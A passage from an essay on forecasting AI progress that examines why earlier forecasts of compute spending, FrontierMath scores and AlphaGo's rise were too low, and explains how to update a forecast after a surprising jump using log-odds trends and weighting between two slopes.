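Slower growth in spending delayed the date more than any other input, moving the median by decades. Training costs have since grown about 3.5-fold a year, so even Epoch AI's range was low for those years, though it was meant to cover a much longer period.

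The last two columns suggest that inputs were only part of the disagreement. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the model's chance by 2070 from 76% to 53%, but the superforecasters' own answer was 3.75%. Most of the gap therefore remains even with their inputs, and better information about spending wouldn't have closed it. They may have doubted that enough compute produces such AI at all, or that the economy could grow so fast if it did.

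Todd's forecasts suggest that predicting the inputs correctly isn't enough. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when a model is used, and correctly predicted that all four would keep working. His numbers were still too low. He says he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a test like FrontierMath, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

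That second mistake is easy to fix by extending the trend in log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), instead of percentage points. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Nine more months at the same pace in log-odds gives 90%, close to the 94% that models reached, while a straight line in percentage points gives 70%. The close match is weak evidence for the method, because the line has only two points, and starting it from o3's 24% at the end of 2024 instead gives 55%.

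Attention to inputs can also make a forecast too optimistic, as speech recognition shows. Brundage thought a bigger push to collect data might have made his forecast come true, but he had seen little progress in collecting more than about 20,000 hours of speech. A forecast of a jump that depends on investment needs to include the probability of that investment, which can easily be small.

The misses since 2022 are also not fully independent. If progress speeds up across the whole field, someone who expected the old rate will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so ten low forecasts may reflect one mistake. The misses are good evidence that forecasters were too slow to accept the new trend, but they only weakly support the claim that forecasters will underestimate the next few years, when growth in spending may slow.

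### Updating after a jump

Todd's halfway forecasts raise the question of how to update a forecast right after a surprising result. The forecaster should treat the level and the slope separately. After checking that the new record came from a comparable test and that ordinary scatter can't explain it, the forecaster should immediately start the forecast from that record. Whether progress will also be faster from now on is uncertain, so it makes sense to keep both the earlier slope and a faster one, and shift weight between them as results come in.

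If results normally scatter around a trend with a standard deviation of σ, a later score *y* changes the odds on the new slope by a factor of

exp([(y − old)² − (y − new)²] / 2σ²)

where "old" and "new" are the scores that the two slopes predict, both starting from the level after the jump.

A forecaster might start with even odds on two slopes, 7.4 and 14 points a year, like those of Epoch AI's index before and after 2024, and assume a scatter of 3 points. After six months, the slopes imply gains of 3.7 and 7 points, and an observed gain of 6.5 raises the probability of the faster slope only to 60%. After a year, they imply gains of 7.4 and 14 points, and an observed gain of 13 raises that probability to 84%, even ignoring the six-month reading. It is therefore reasonable to hesitate for the first six months, but not to keep the forecast halfway between the two slopes after a year.

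Forecasters should also avoid averaging the two slopes into one. After two years, the slopes give gains of 14.8 and 28 points. The midpoint, 21.4, is more than two standard deviations from either, so it is one of the less likely results. Publishing a distribution with two peaks is better.

The starting odds should favour the old slope after a one-off purchase, and the new slope when the method is still immature or the sponsor will keep funding the work.

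Once a sponsor has arrived, the forecast needs an estimate of how fast that sponsor's program will improve in place of the yearly chance that a sponsor arrives. When DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui in January 2016, the winning version of AlphaGo was about 360 Elo below Lee Sedol. At the old rate of 200 Elo a year, closing that gap would have taken 1.8 years. Updating only the program's level would have cut most of the original eight years from the forecast, but DeepMind closed the remaining gap within five months of the Fan Hui match. The old rate came from the work of a few enthusiasts, and by then a team of about 20 was working on AlphaGo with Google's processors.
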